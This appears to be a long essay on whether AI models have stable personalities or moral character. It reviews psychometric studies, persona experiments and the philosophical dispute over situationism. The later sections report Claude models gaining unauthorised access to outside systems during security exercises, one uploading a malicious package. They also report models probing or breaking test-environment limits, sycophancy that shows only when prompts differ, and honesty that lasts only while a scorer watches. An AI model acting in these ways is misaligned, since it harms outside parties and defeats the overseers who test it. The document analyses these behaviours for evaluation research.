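| Stable within a task | correlation between two random halves of a model's runs on a task | 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistent across tasks | correlation between models' averages on two tasks, averaged over all pairs of tasks | 0.3 | 118 |
| Distinguishes models | share of the variance among runs that comes from the model | 0.10 | 79 |

The stability figure is corrected with the Spearman-Brown formula for two halves, 2r/(1 + r), so a raw correlation of 0.54 is just enough to meet the threshold. Zhao and colleagues set the consistency threshold at 0.3 because correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed that.

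The consistency test removed 61 features. Models showed these features reliably within a task, but the models' ranking on them changed too much from one task to another. Conditional dispositions and local shifts would both produce this pattern. Anyone looking for if-then profiles in AI agents could start with these features, for instance by checking whether the ranking changes in the same way in every task that involves a live user.

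Of the 79 features that passed, 48 are linguistic (45% of the linguistic features) and 31 are functional (15% of the functional ones). A model's way of writing therefore seems to carry over more often than its way of working. The gap may be partly noise, since many functional features describe rare sequences that are hard to measure.

The functional features that passed have a median correlation of 0.51 across tasks, and the linguistic ones 0.48. These correlations are between averages over many runs, and averaging raises a correlation, so they can't be compared directly with the human figure of about 0.30. The third test allows a fairer comparison, because the share of variance that comes from the model is roughly the correlation to expect between two single runs by the same model. That share is 0.24 for the amount of planning, and its median for the functional features is 0.16. Both are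 below the human figure, so a model's behaviour is no more predictable from one run to another than a person's is from one occasion to another.

### Six factors

Factor analysis, the method behind the Big Five, reduced the 79 features to two functional factors (planful and deliberate) and four linguistic ones.

| Factor | What a high scorer does | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | states a next step almost every time, and plans again after checking | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
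| Deliberate | analyses each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano |
| Talkative | writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
| Responsible | writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models |
| Energetic | narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax-M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
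| Absolutist | uses many negations and words like "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | most models are near the average |

The factors are narrower than their names suggest. The "responsible" factor measures courteous, cooperative wording, rather than whether an agent takes care not to delete the wrong files. The "talkative" factor concerns the form of sentences, and a talkative model does not necessarily write more than others. Only the two functional factors describe how an agent goes about its work.

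Newer models tend to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and much less "responsible" (−0.68) and energetic (−0.53). Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agentic work rewards terse, plan-driven execution. Planfulness also correlates with agents' success at 0.38, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that planfulness directly helps agents succeed. Newer models are probably more capable for many other reasons, and this alone could make planfulness and success rise together.

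### How far the ranking carries

To check that no single task had created the factors, the researchers removed each of the 12 tasks in turn and repeated the analysis. Both functional factors were almost unchanged every time. The absolutist factor was the least stable and changed considerably without the software engineering tasks. This is good evidence that the factors are real patterns in the data. It is not quite a test of transfer, but the researchers could run one on the same data by calculating each model's scores from eleven tasks and using them to predict its rank on the twelfth.

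The tasks are also less varied than their division into 12 categories implies. Just over half of the analysed runs (14,296 of 27,803) come from two collections of results on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work at a computer's command line. Its problems fall into six of the 12 categories, including science, security and software engineering. Part of the consistency "across tasks" is therefore consistency across subjects within the same environment. A ranking that is stable across security and science problems at the command line might change when the agent has to calm an angry customer.

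The labels behind the functional factors are another weak point. The model gpt-oss-120b labelled every trajectory, and a person labelled 56 steps from eight of them. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model labelled 22 steps as planning, and the person labelled 11. The model may still have ranked the agents fairly, since it labelled all of their trajectories. But it may have responded to phrases that sound like planning, and if so, even the planful factor partly reflects style.

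OpenAI's models may score low on this factor for a similar reason. OpenAI does not publish the full reasoning of its commercial reasoning models, so a plan made there would not appear in the record. This cannot fully explain the low scores, because GPT-4.1, which does no hidden reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning is open, also score more than one standard deviation below the average.

The traits seem to be specific to a model version rather than to a company or product line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.19 standard deviations above the average for planfulness, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, scored 1.98. GPT-5.1 had the lowest score of all, −2.65, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.86. Even the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by almost two standard deviations, though some of that may be because their recorded tasks and harnesses differ. An operator who has learned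 an agent's habits may have to learn them again after an update.

Zhao and colleagues compared models with each other and did not assign personas. Their results show that differences in training can produce tendencies that hold across a range of technical work. They don't show that a persona prompt or a short fine-tuning run can do the same. Researchers could test this by making several variants of one model, each with a different induced profile, and putting them through the same tasks and filters. If the variants kept their ranking as well as these 80 models did, the induced profiles would be as general as the models' own tendencies.

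### What models say about themselves

Zhao and colleagues found only weak correlations between the traits models showed in their runs and how the models described themselves. The correlation between energetic language and self-reported extraversion was 0.07, and the correlation between planfulness and self-reported conscientiousness was 0.12. Models that wrote more cooperatively described themselves as slightly less agreeable (−0.20). None of these correlations is statistically significant. Asking a model about its personality would take much less work than analysing thousands of runs, but these results don't show that its answers would match its behaviour.

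The correlations are also imprecise. The published p-values imply that about 65 models had questionnaire scores, and with that many models a correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.31. The upper end is as high as the typical human figure, so the extraversion result alone can't rule out a link of that size. But if such links existed, it would be odd for all the matched pairs to have such low correlations.

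Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, used behavioural tests that psychologists had already connected with personality in people. They gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and another about self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. The models then did four tasks:

- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. More cards mean more risk.
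- In a test of stereotypes, it matches names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- In a test of honesty, it answers factual questions, some about invented things, and states its confidence twice. The researchers compared its confidence with its accuracy, and the first statement with the second.
- In a test of sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion, and may change its answer.

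About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, whereas unrelated scores should produce only about 5%. The questionnaires may therefore contain some information about behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links went in the direction that studies of people would predict, and chance would give 50%, so anyone who reads a model's "agreeableness" as they would a person's will be wrong about half the time. Qwen3 235B was the only individual model that matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

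The study by Han and colleagues can't settle whether agreeable models are more sycophantic than disagreeable ones. Its results for individual models relate changes in a model's answers about itself to changes in the same model's behaviour, and these changes came only from three default prompts, three randomness settings and repeated runs. A model that always described itself as agreeable and always gave way to users would show no correlation in such a test, even though its self-description would be accurate.

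The questionnaire answers alone would give good reason to think that the models had coherent personalities. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Afterwards the models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their answers varied less. This fits the flattering self-descriptions that Mainz University reported. Self-regulation scores also rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as they do in people.

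### Personas that change the answers

Han and colleagues then gave the same 12 models a persona prompt for either agreeableness or self-regulation, worded three ways. They measured its effect by how well they could tell from a model's scores whether it had the persona.

| Persona | Coefficient for the matching questionnaire score | Coefficient for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
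| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

These coefficients come from logistic regression, so raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. With a typical coefficient of 3.95, a model that scores one standard deviation higher on agreeableness has about 50 times the odds of having the agreeable persona, if its other questionnaire scores are the same. For sycophancy, a coefficient of 0.03 multiplies the odds by only 1.03, so the behaviour is a much weaker sign of the persona than the questionnaire score is. One of the three wordings did make agreeable models measurably more sycophantic, but the effect was small.

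Personas can change what models do as well as what they say. The researchers chose sycophancy and risk-taking for this experiment because these two had given the most puzzling results before, so they were testing personas where the link already looked weak. In other experiments, changes in agreeableness have had large effects on behaviour. A disagreeable prompt almost eliminated deals between GPT-4o buyers and sellers, and steering made Mistral-Nemo far more forgiving in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Models trained on questionnaire answers also lied more often. We therefore cannot tell from a change in a questionnaire score which behaviours have changed with it, or whether any have.

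The personas also changed the answers in ways that don't match human personality. In people, self-regulation tends to correlate with agreeableness and openness, and the assistants' default answers showed the same pattern, but the self-regulation persona lowered both agreeableness and openness. It also affected conscientiousness more than it affected self-regulation, perhaps because the models treated the description as that of a strict, dutiful person.

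### Asking about a specific intention

Most of the same researchers later argued that they had been asking the wrong questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20 in the work they cite. They turned to psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior. It holds that people form an intention based on their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have over it, and that this intention leads to the act. Questions based on the theory name the behaviour and the setting, such as whether someone intends to turn over cards carefully in this game, whereas a Big Five item is about whether they are cautious in general. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

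Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and repeated versions of the four tasks. They put the questions and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones, where the model had no record of its answers when it did the task. The table gives the correlations between self-report and behaviour, using attitude for honesty and intention for the rest. The last column gives the correlation between each model's behaviour in the two arrangements.

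| Behaviour | One conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour in one against behaviour in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average for the three tasks other than stereotyping was 0.40, close to the human figure. The best Big Five trait for each of those tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a behaviour, three were statistically significant, fewer than would be expected by chance. Unreliable answers probably don't explain this, because when the models had personas, their answers to the questions for each Big Five trait were about as consistent with each other as people's answers are.

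In tests of sycophancy, the models almost never gave way to the user if they had answered questions about relying on independent judgement earlier in the same conversation. In a fresh conversation, several of them gave way most of the time, and Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost completely reversed their behaviour. The questions had evidently acted as a hint, which the models followed only within that conversation. A safety tester who asks a model about flattery and then tests it in the same chat could therefore approve a model that flatters users in everyday use.

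Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall when the conversations were separate. The average correlation between attitude and honesty was 0.53, but this depends on three models with correlations between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven of the others were at 0.15 or below.

### What the correlations measure

Some of these numbers are hard to interpret because of the method behind them. For each task, the researchers asked about two policies, such as "sort without bias" and "sort quickly by intuition". They scored how well the model's behaviour matched each policy, and combined both policies in one correlation.

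Suppose a model strongly endorses sorting without bias (5 out of 5) and endorses sorting by intuition much less (2 out of 5), but makes the same stereotyped associations in both cases. Its behaviour matches the second policy well and the first badly, so there is a strong negative correlation between how much the model endorses a policy and how well its behaviour matches it, even though the behaviour never changed.

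Kocielnik and colleagues compare the negative result for stereotyping to what happens when people try so hard to suppress a bias that it gets stronger. The example suggests a simpler reading, that models approve of fairness but stereotype anyway. The models' almost identical behaviour on this task in the two arrangements (0.98) supports this reading.

The researchers also ran a stricter analysis to test whether a larger difference in a model's endorsement of two opposite policies goes with a larger difference in its behaviour. In this analysis, the correlation within one conversation rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for risk-taking, fell from 0.47 to −0.02 for sycophancy, and changed from −0.59 to 0.16 for stereotyping. The analysis doesn't cover honesty, which had no pair of opposite policies. Risk-taking therefore provides the best evidence that a model's stated intention goes with what it does next,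 but that link was weak when the two were measured in separate conversations.

The comparison with people is also loose. The human figure of 0.47 shows that people with stronger intentions act on them more than other people do, while the figure of 0.40 describes how one model's answers and behaviour vary together across prompts and settings. Testing whether a questionnaire can identify the riskier of two models requires comparing models, and 11 are very few for that. On average, models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks, as theory predicts, but models that described themselves as more open showed more stereotyping, contrary to the prediction.

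The researchers gave each model 30 character descriptions, which made its self-reports more stable between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But no model that had lost the link between self-report and behaviour regained it, and for honesty the average correlation between the two fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its assistant a detailed persona may therefore find that the assistant describes itself more consistently but does not act more consistently.

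### Scores that move with the test

Questionnaire scores can also change for reasons unrelated to how a model will behave. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questionnaires with the questions in 250 random orders. Even with the usual source of randomness in the models' answers switched off, changing the order changed the answers. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on individual questions with a five-point scale.

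This variation is less of a concern for a whole trait than for a single question, because a Big Five score in this questionnaire averages eight to ten answers. If the answers varied independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per question would shrink to about 0.1 for the average of nine. Averaging would help much less if one early question shifted all the later answers in the same direction, which is possible because the models could see their previous answers.

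Some obvious ways to make models' answers more consistent did not work. Models generally gave more variable answers when they reasoned first, though most were more certain of each answer. Tosato and colleagues attribute the extra variation to models producing a different justification each time and following it to a different conclusion. They also rewrote items that make little sense for a chatbot, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but answers varied just as much. Models answered more consistently when given the persona of a Buddhist monk than as the default assistant, but less consistently when given a persona based on the symptoms of schizophrenia.

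Describing circumstances to a model can move its scores much further. When Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that it had been through a divorce, its neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion score fell by 10.3, on a scale with a maximum of 60. Without a story, repeated tests gave nearly the same scores. They also told the model to take the event into account, so its gloomier answers may just be a sensible continuation of the story. The change in scores doesn't show that the model would handle its next task differently.

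Personas largely kept their order under this pressure. Prompts for high and low extraversion gave GPT-4o-mini average scores of 52.5 and 20.9. The divorce lowered the high scores by 3.3 points and raised the low ones by 0.7. The gap shrank from about 32 points to about 28, but the extraverted persona still described itself as far more extraverted than the introverted one. The gap may have shrunk only because scores near the ends of a scale have more room to move towards the middle.

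The traits a model shows can depend on the language of the questions. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026) reports on a study in *Royal Society Open Science* in which Chinese researchers gave the 60-question BFI-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese. They repeated each test 30 times, and several models had different personality scores in the two languages. Dolan's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which models gave more relationship-focused and context-aware answers in Chinese, and more individualistic and analytical ones in English.

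A difference in questionnaire scores between languages could come from the model or from the test, since a translated statement may be slightly easier to agree with than the original. Researchers could help separate these causes by also giving several models the same negotiation in both languages. If the scores changed but the bargaining did not, the translation would be the more likely cause. If both changed by about the same amount in every model, language would be acting like any other situation, shifting all the models together without changing their ranking.

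## When a persona counts as character

People who call an agent "planful" or "talkative" are describing how it works. When they call it "honest" or "ruthless", they are also judging it and predicting what it will do when nobody is checking, so they are attributing character to it. An agent could be more talkative than its rivals in every task without giving anyone a reason to trust it.

### Personality and character

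Philosophers don't agree on what separates character from the rest of personality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes two proposals. One is that people are at least partly responsible for their character traits. The other is that character traits make a person open to assessment by the relevant norms. Moral norms apply to Machiavellianism but not to extraversion, so only Machiavellianism counts as character under the second proposal. This proposal is easier to apply to AI models, because we can ask whether a model's conduct meets a moral standard without first deciding whether a model can be responsible for anything.

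Good conduct is not enough to establish good character. Suppose two shop assistants always give the right change, one because the money belongs to the customer and the other because there is a camera above the till. They behave alike only while the camera works. In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), the philosopher Rachana Kamtekar similarly argues that psychologists' experiments test for isolated habits of stereotyped behaviour, whereas character in the traditional sense involves how people reason.

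Character also has to hold when incentives work against it, as they do once the camera is broken. Doris (1998) notes in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* that if we know a sailor is courageous, we ordinarily expect them to do their duty on a sinking ship, even if we have never seen them on one.

AI developers often use the word "character" more loosely. *An Introduction to Character Training* (RLHF Book, 2026) describes the aim of character training as a stable persona that underlies every conversation. A model that is sarcastic in every conversation would meet this aim, although sarcasm is hardly a moral quality. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) separates whether a system can have stable dispositions from whether those dispositions are good. An agent that cheats whenever it would benefit would still have a character, even though its dispositions are bad.

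### The argument that a persona is not character

The experiments on transfer suggest a short argument:

1. Character requires dispositions that hold across varied relevant situations.
2. Induced personas mostly change behaviour within particular environments.
3. So an induced persona is not character.

The word "mostly" allows exceptions, so the argument can show at best that most induced personas are not character. Some philosophers also think hardly any human meets the argument's requirement of consistency, though it sounds reasonable.

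### Do people meet the requirement?

In the late 1990s, Gilbert Harman and John Doris used psychologists' old dispute about traits to argue against the Aristotelian idea of character. Their position is called situationism. Doris begins with a 1972 experiment in which a stranger dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Fourteen of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin slot helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing.

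In another experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, 65% of participants followed orders to give another person electric shocks they believed were lethal.

Harman and Doris object that trivial features of a situation seem to decide whether people behave well. A compassionate person should respond to someone's need for help, and finding a dime in a phone booth doesn't change that need. Their objection isn't just that people behave badly, since most of those who found a dime behaved well.

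Doris concludes that people have "local" traits, which are tied to particular situations, rather than general ones. A person might reliably help pick up a stranger's dropped papers after finding a dime, and reliably walk past them otherwise. The same person can be disposed to honesty in some situations and dishonesty in others, so their personality is fragmented. Someone with a full list of a friend's local traits could still predict the friend's behaviour well, but "honest" would be a poor summary of the list.

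Critics have questioned the experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the phone booth result had replication problems, though many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. It also describes a study of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in 91% of incidents. However, most bystanders did not intervene; on average, fewer than four of about 16 did.

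The philosophers Nancy Snow and Daniel Russell reply by citing the if-then profiles that Mischel and Shoda found in children. A trait tied to a feature such as criticism can be broad, because criticism can occur almost anywhere. But if-then profiles can also be narrow, and even a very stable one need not be virtuous, such as that of a person who lies whenever the truth would be embarrassing.

Christian Miller argues that most people have "mixed" traits, which are as broad as the traditional virtues and vices but neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. For example, someone might help readily when alone but hold back whenever helping could make them look foolish, whether in a shop, on a street or in a laboratory. Such traits would explain the result with the unresponsive stranger without supposing that the participants lacked broad traits.

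These replies suggest a better requirement for character, which is that an agent respond similarly to morally relevant features wherever they occur and ignore irrelevant ones. Its behaviour can still vary between situations. An honest doctor, for example, tells a patient the diagnosis but refuses to tell the patient's employer. A conditional disposition can meet this requirement if its condition is morally relevant, such as whether the listener has a right to the information. A disposition to help others only after finding a dime is not a virtue, however stable it is.

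### The parity objection

If most people fail the test, applying it only to AI personas is unfair. Someone who calls a colleague honest after a few pleasant meetings, but won't call a model honest after it has passed hundreds of varied tests, is holding the model to a stricter standard. But the fact that most people fail doesn't show that personas have character, because it could equally mean that most people lack it.

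It is possible to meet this standard. According to a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Doris claims that robust traits are much rarer than people think, not that nobody has one. Many defenders of Aristotle accept this, and Aristotle himself thought virtue was rare. We can therefore keep this demanding standard and accept that both people and models often fall short of it.

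There is also a practical reason to ask for more evidence about models. Doris points out that people seem consistent partly because their lives contain a fairly regular range of situations. A friend who is honest in those situations is honest enough for most purposes. A widely used model faces far more varied situations, and some users search for the ones in which it misbehaves. Even if a model were as consistent as a person, people would find its weak points more often.

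### Do personas meet it?

The claim that personas mostly affect behaviour in particular environments fits prompted personas better than trained ones. Fine-tuned traits have appeared in tasks quite unlike the training examples, and some differences between models persist across many kinds of technical work.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence directly about ethical outlooks. The researchers trained a small model, Mistral-7B, only to be helpful, then fine-tuned copies of it, each on answers written to fit one of four constitutions. Three were based on ethical theories: judging acts by their consequences, following duties whatever the consequences, and cultivating virtues. The fourth required the model to submit to human authority.

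Each copy learned from 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers. The other half covered many kinds of harmful request for the "broad" copies, but only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" ones. The narrow copies still became safer than the original model, both on a general safety test and on specific kinds of harm excluded from their training data. They also tended to agree with the ethical theory they were trained on. For example, a narrow copy trained on the consequentialist constitution agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty.

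Del Pinal and colleagues use the philosophical term "projectability" for how well such a pattern extends to new cases. The four constitutions ranked differently for safety after broad training than after narrow training. The constitution that works best on familiar requests may therefore not be the one that extends best to unfamiliar ones.

This is good evidence of transfer between kinds of harm, but much weaker evidence of character. Refusing harmful requests may be a single skill that works for both harassment and weapons. Agreement with ethical statements is a self-report. Neither test gave the models anything to gain by abandoning their principles, so we don't know whether the consequentialist model would still act for the best outcome if doing so meant failing at a task.

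So the second premise is too strong as a general claim about personas. Many prompted personas have narrow effects, and training can produce broader but still incomplete effects.

### What would have the character?

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would depend on what is supposed to have the character. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, summarises the philosopher David Chalmers's list of things a user might be talking to: the model, the hardware running it, a "virtual instance" of the model spread over several machines, or a single conversation thread. A different set of candidates is more useful for questions about character.

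| Possible bearer | Conduct that would show its character | What can end the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | what the model does under every prompt and persona | retraining |
| The trained assistant | what it does in its default role | retraining, or a conversation that draws it out of the role |
| The prompted persona | what it does while the description is in its context | deleting the prompt |
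| The model with its prompt, tools and filters | what the whole product does in use | changing any of these parts |

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, doubt that there is any character behind the role. In their example, a person playing twenty questions thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a model just produces each answer to fit the previous ones, unless it has written an object down somewhere. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

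Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of a model's role. The model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, without ever settling on one. They conclude that a model is role-play "all the way down", with no true voice behind its roles. On this view, neither threats coaxed from a model nor an honest persona shows that the model itself is threatening or honest.

Shanahan and colleagues write about models before the training that turns them into assistants, so their paper doesn't settle whether that training creates something more stable. They also accept that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look unimportant once a model can affect the world, for example by sending email. A model that is only playing a fraudster can still cause someone to lose money.

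Researchers at Anthropic have since given the trained assistant a larger role in the explanation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, asking whether the Assistant is honest is like asking whether a character in a novel is honest, except that the Assistant answers real questions and uses real tools.

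One of their experiments suggests that the training lets the Assistant's preferences influence text in which the Assistant isn't speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task that the model prefers and one that it strongly disfavours, and had the model continue the user's words rather than reply. In one example, where heads meant the preferred task, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before the later training, the model typically gave each side about the same probability.

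Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so a tester who fully understood the Assistant's character could predict the model's behaviour. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which persona to show, for instance whichever one keeps users engaged. At the other extreme, the model has alien aims and uses the Assistant as a mask, which it could drop in some new situation even if the Assistant had seemed honest in every test.

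Even without a mask, an assistant may not stay in its role. According to Marks and colleagues, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that some kinds of conversation, such as emotional ones, could make a model drift away from its usual persona. A therapy assistant's training might therefore have less influence in emotional conversations, where it matters most.

Anthropic has said that it trains Claude to have generally good character, though it regards human-like behaviour as the default result of training and not something developers must work to instil. Developers' statements describe their aims, but whether the training succeeds can be judged only by how the model behaves.

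Some philosophers look for the character in the conversation. Jonathan Birch calls the lasting companion in a chat an illusion, because different computers may process each step and only the text connects them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that a character is a pattern in the exchange between user and model, so it can survive a change of computer. They consider the pattern real if attributing beliefs and desires to the character is the most efficient way to predict the conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also links the thing we talk to with the memory of a conversation, but describes it as a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs".

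The idea that a pattern is real if it helps prediction suits this topic, because a trait that transfers helps predict behaviour in a new situation. But something that exists only within one conversation can't have a very lasting disposition. A user who wants to know whether tomorrow's chat will be as honest as today's is asking about something that both chats share.

Zare argues that current models lack character, whatever we take the bearer of that character to be. Zare thinks character requires a body or something similar that gives the system a stake in what happens, a history that builds up over time, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Zare doesn't claim to prove that no other design could have character. A history and a self-model would probably make a system's values steadier. Whether a system needs a stake is more debatable if the aim is to predict its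 conduct, since an agent with nothing to gain might resist bribery better than most people do. Having a stake matters more to whether the agent would deserve praise for resisting.

For most purposes, the trained assistant seems the best candidate for having character, because it persists across conversations and developers can shape and test it. A prompted persona is a weaker candidate because an operator can replace it in seconds. The argument's conclusion therefore doesn't settle whether a model has any character. A boastful pirate persona may be only a role, while the assistant playing it reliably refuses to deceive the user about anything important.

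### An actor, an accountant and an outside scorer

A persona that began as a role can become character. Suppose an actor playing a generous man gives away his own money for forty years, even when nobody is watching. It would be odd to deny that he is generous just because he began by acting, but there would be reason to doubt it if he would stop on the day his contract ended. To find out whether a model's persona has become character, a tester must therefore remove whatever rewards the model for staying in the role.

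"Honest" is too broad a word for an accountant who never misleads a client but often lies to friends, though "honest accountant" may be right. If the accountant thinks that clients have a right to the truth because they are paying for it, the honesty should extend to a new firm and to a client who would never notice a false figure. If the accountant only fears dismissal, the honesty may end once they have a secure job offer elsewhere. Testers can look for the same difference in a model that is truthful in customer service by varying whether the customer depends on the answer and whether anyone seems to be monitoring the conversation, then seeing which of these changes the model's behaviour.

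An agent whose openness disappears without an outside scorer is a simpler case. If the scorer rated honesty instead, a company could truthfully say that its product rarely lies while the scorer is attached, but it would have no reason to call the model itself honest. A person may also need outside help to behave well, such as a friend who keeps them away from casinos. But the person can see why they need the help and arrange it themselves, and they deserve some credit for that. The game-playing agents had no say in whether they had a scorer.

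### Irrelevant stories and real systems

Real models have also been influenced by morally irrelevant features, much like the people in the phone booth. Shaw and colleagues found that their short stories changed how models judged other people's behaviour as well as what the models chose to do themselves. They had four models rate 500 everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, an unpleasant story raised the probability of "wrong" by 48 percentage points compared with no story, and by 53 compared with a neutral one. The unpleasant content clearly mattered here, unlike in Llama's moral choices.

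Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made some of them more sensitive to it. The written reasoning of Qwen3-4B, another small model, may explain why. In one case the model was asked what to do, but it partly answered by considering what the person would be likely to do if an unpleasant experience with a roommate had put them in a bad mood. Shaw and colleagues suggest that good behaviour under bad conditions may be rare in training text.

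These models would fail even the revised requirement for character, at least in these tests. But three of the four were small, and the effects on GPT-4.1, the only large one, were consistently weaker. The results don't show how much a mood-setting story would affect the leading models of late 2026.

The most serious case involved much more capable models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

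Anthropic now describes Mythos 5's behaviour in the incident as reckless and its reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. At first it thought, roughly, that the model had been deceived about whether the systems were real. That would have made the incident weak evidence about the model's character, just as an actor who fires a real gun believing it to be a prop is not a murderer. Anthropic changed its view after rerunning parts of the record with clearer signs that the systems were real. These signs made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

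Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its conduct was still reckless because it had hardly questioned its assumption, but it did respond to a morally relevant fact when given one.

It is harder to say whether "reckless" names a general trait. Anthropic put eight models through simulated security exercises that had no permitted solution, and through coding tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking the limits of their test environment. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of the security runs and tried to cross the limits in 59% of the coding runs. But Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the limits in the coding tasks, yet took severely harmful actions in 33% of the security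 runs, a higher rate than five of the other models.

The correlation between the eight models' ranks in the two scenarios, calculated from the published rates, is zero. Eight models are too few to rule out a real link, and Anthropic warns against drawing exact rankings from these tests. Still, a buyer who wanted the least reckless model would have chosen a different one depending on the scenario they looked at.

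### What "this model is honest" can claim

The sentence "this model is honest" can stand for several claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself as honest | "It says that it is honest" |
| It answered truthfully in one kind of task with one prompt | "It was truthful in this task, with this prompt" |
| It was also truthful when a lie would have paid and seemed safe | "It is honest in this kind of task, even under temptation" |
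| It did the same in new kinds of task, chosen in advance, with varied prompts and irrelevant details | "It is generally honest", with a failure rate and a model version |

A model can pass every test and still fail often enough to matter. Suppose it tells no lies in 300 independent tests. If its true rate of lying were 1%, it would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99^300 is about 0.05). At that 1% rate, a service with 100,000 similar conversations a day could produce 1,000 lies daily. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the conversations. If all 300 were geography questions, they would be little evidence of whether the model admits to having deleted a file.

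Testers can't sample every situation, so they should begin where a failure would do the most damage and where the model has something to lose by being honest. A coding agent should be tested on tasks it can't complete as instructed, where it could either report failure or fake a result. A therapy assistant should be tested in a long conversation with a distressed user who wants false reassurance. An agent with access to outside systems should be tested where its permission is unclear and there are conflicting signs of whether those systems are real. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that combined such conflicting signs with a task that had no permitted solution, and its pre-release checks had not revealed behaviour as serious as that in the incidents.

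After that, testers should vary details that shouldn't matter, such as an unpleasant story earlier in the conversation. They should also repeat the tests with the prompt and tools that the product will use. If the product's honesty depends on a filter, testers should claim honesty only for the product with that filter.

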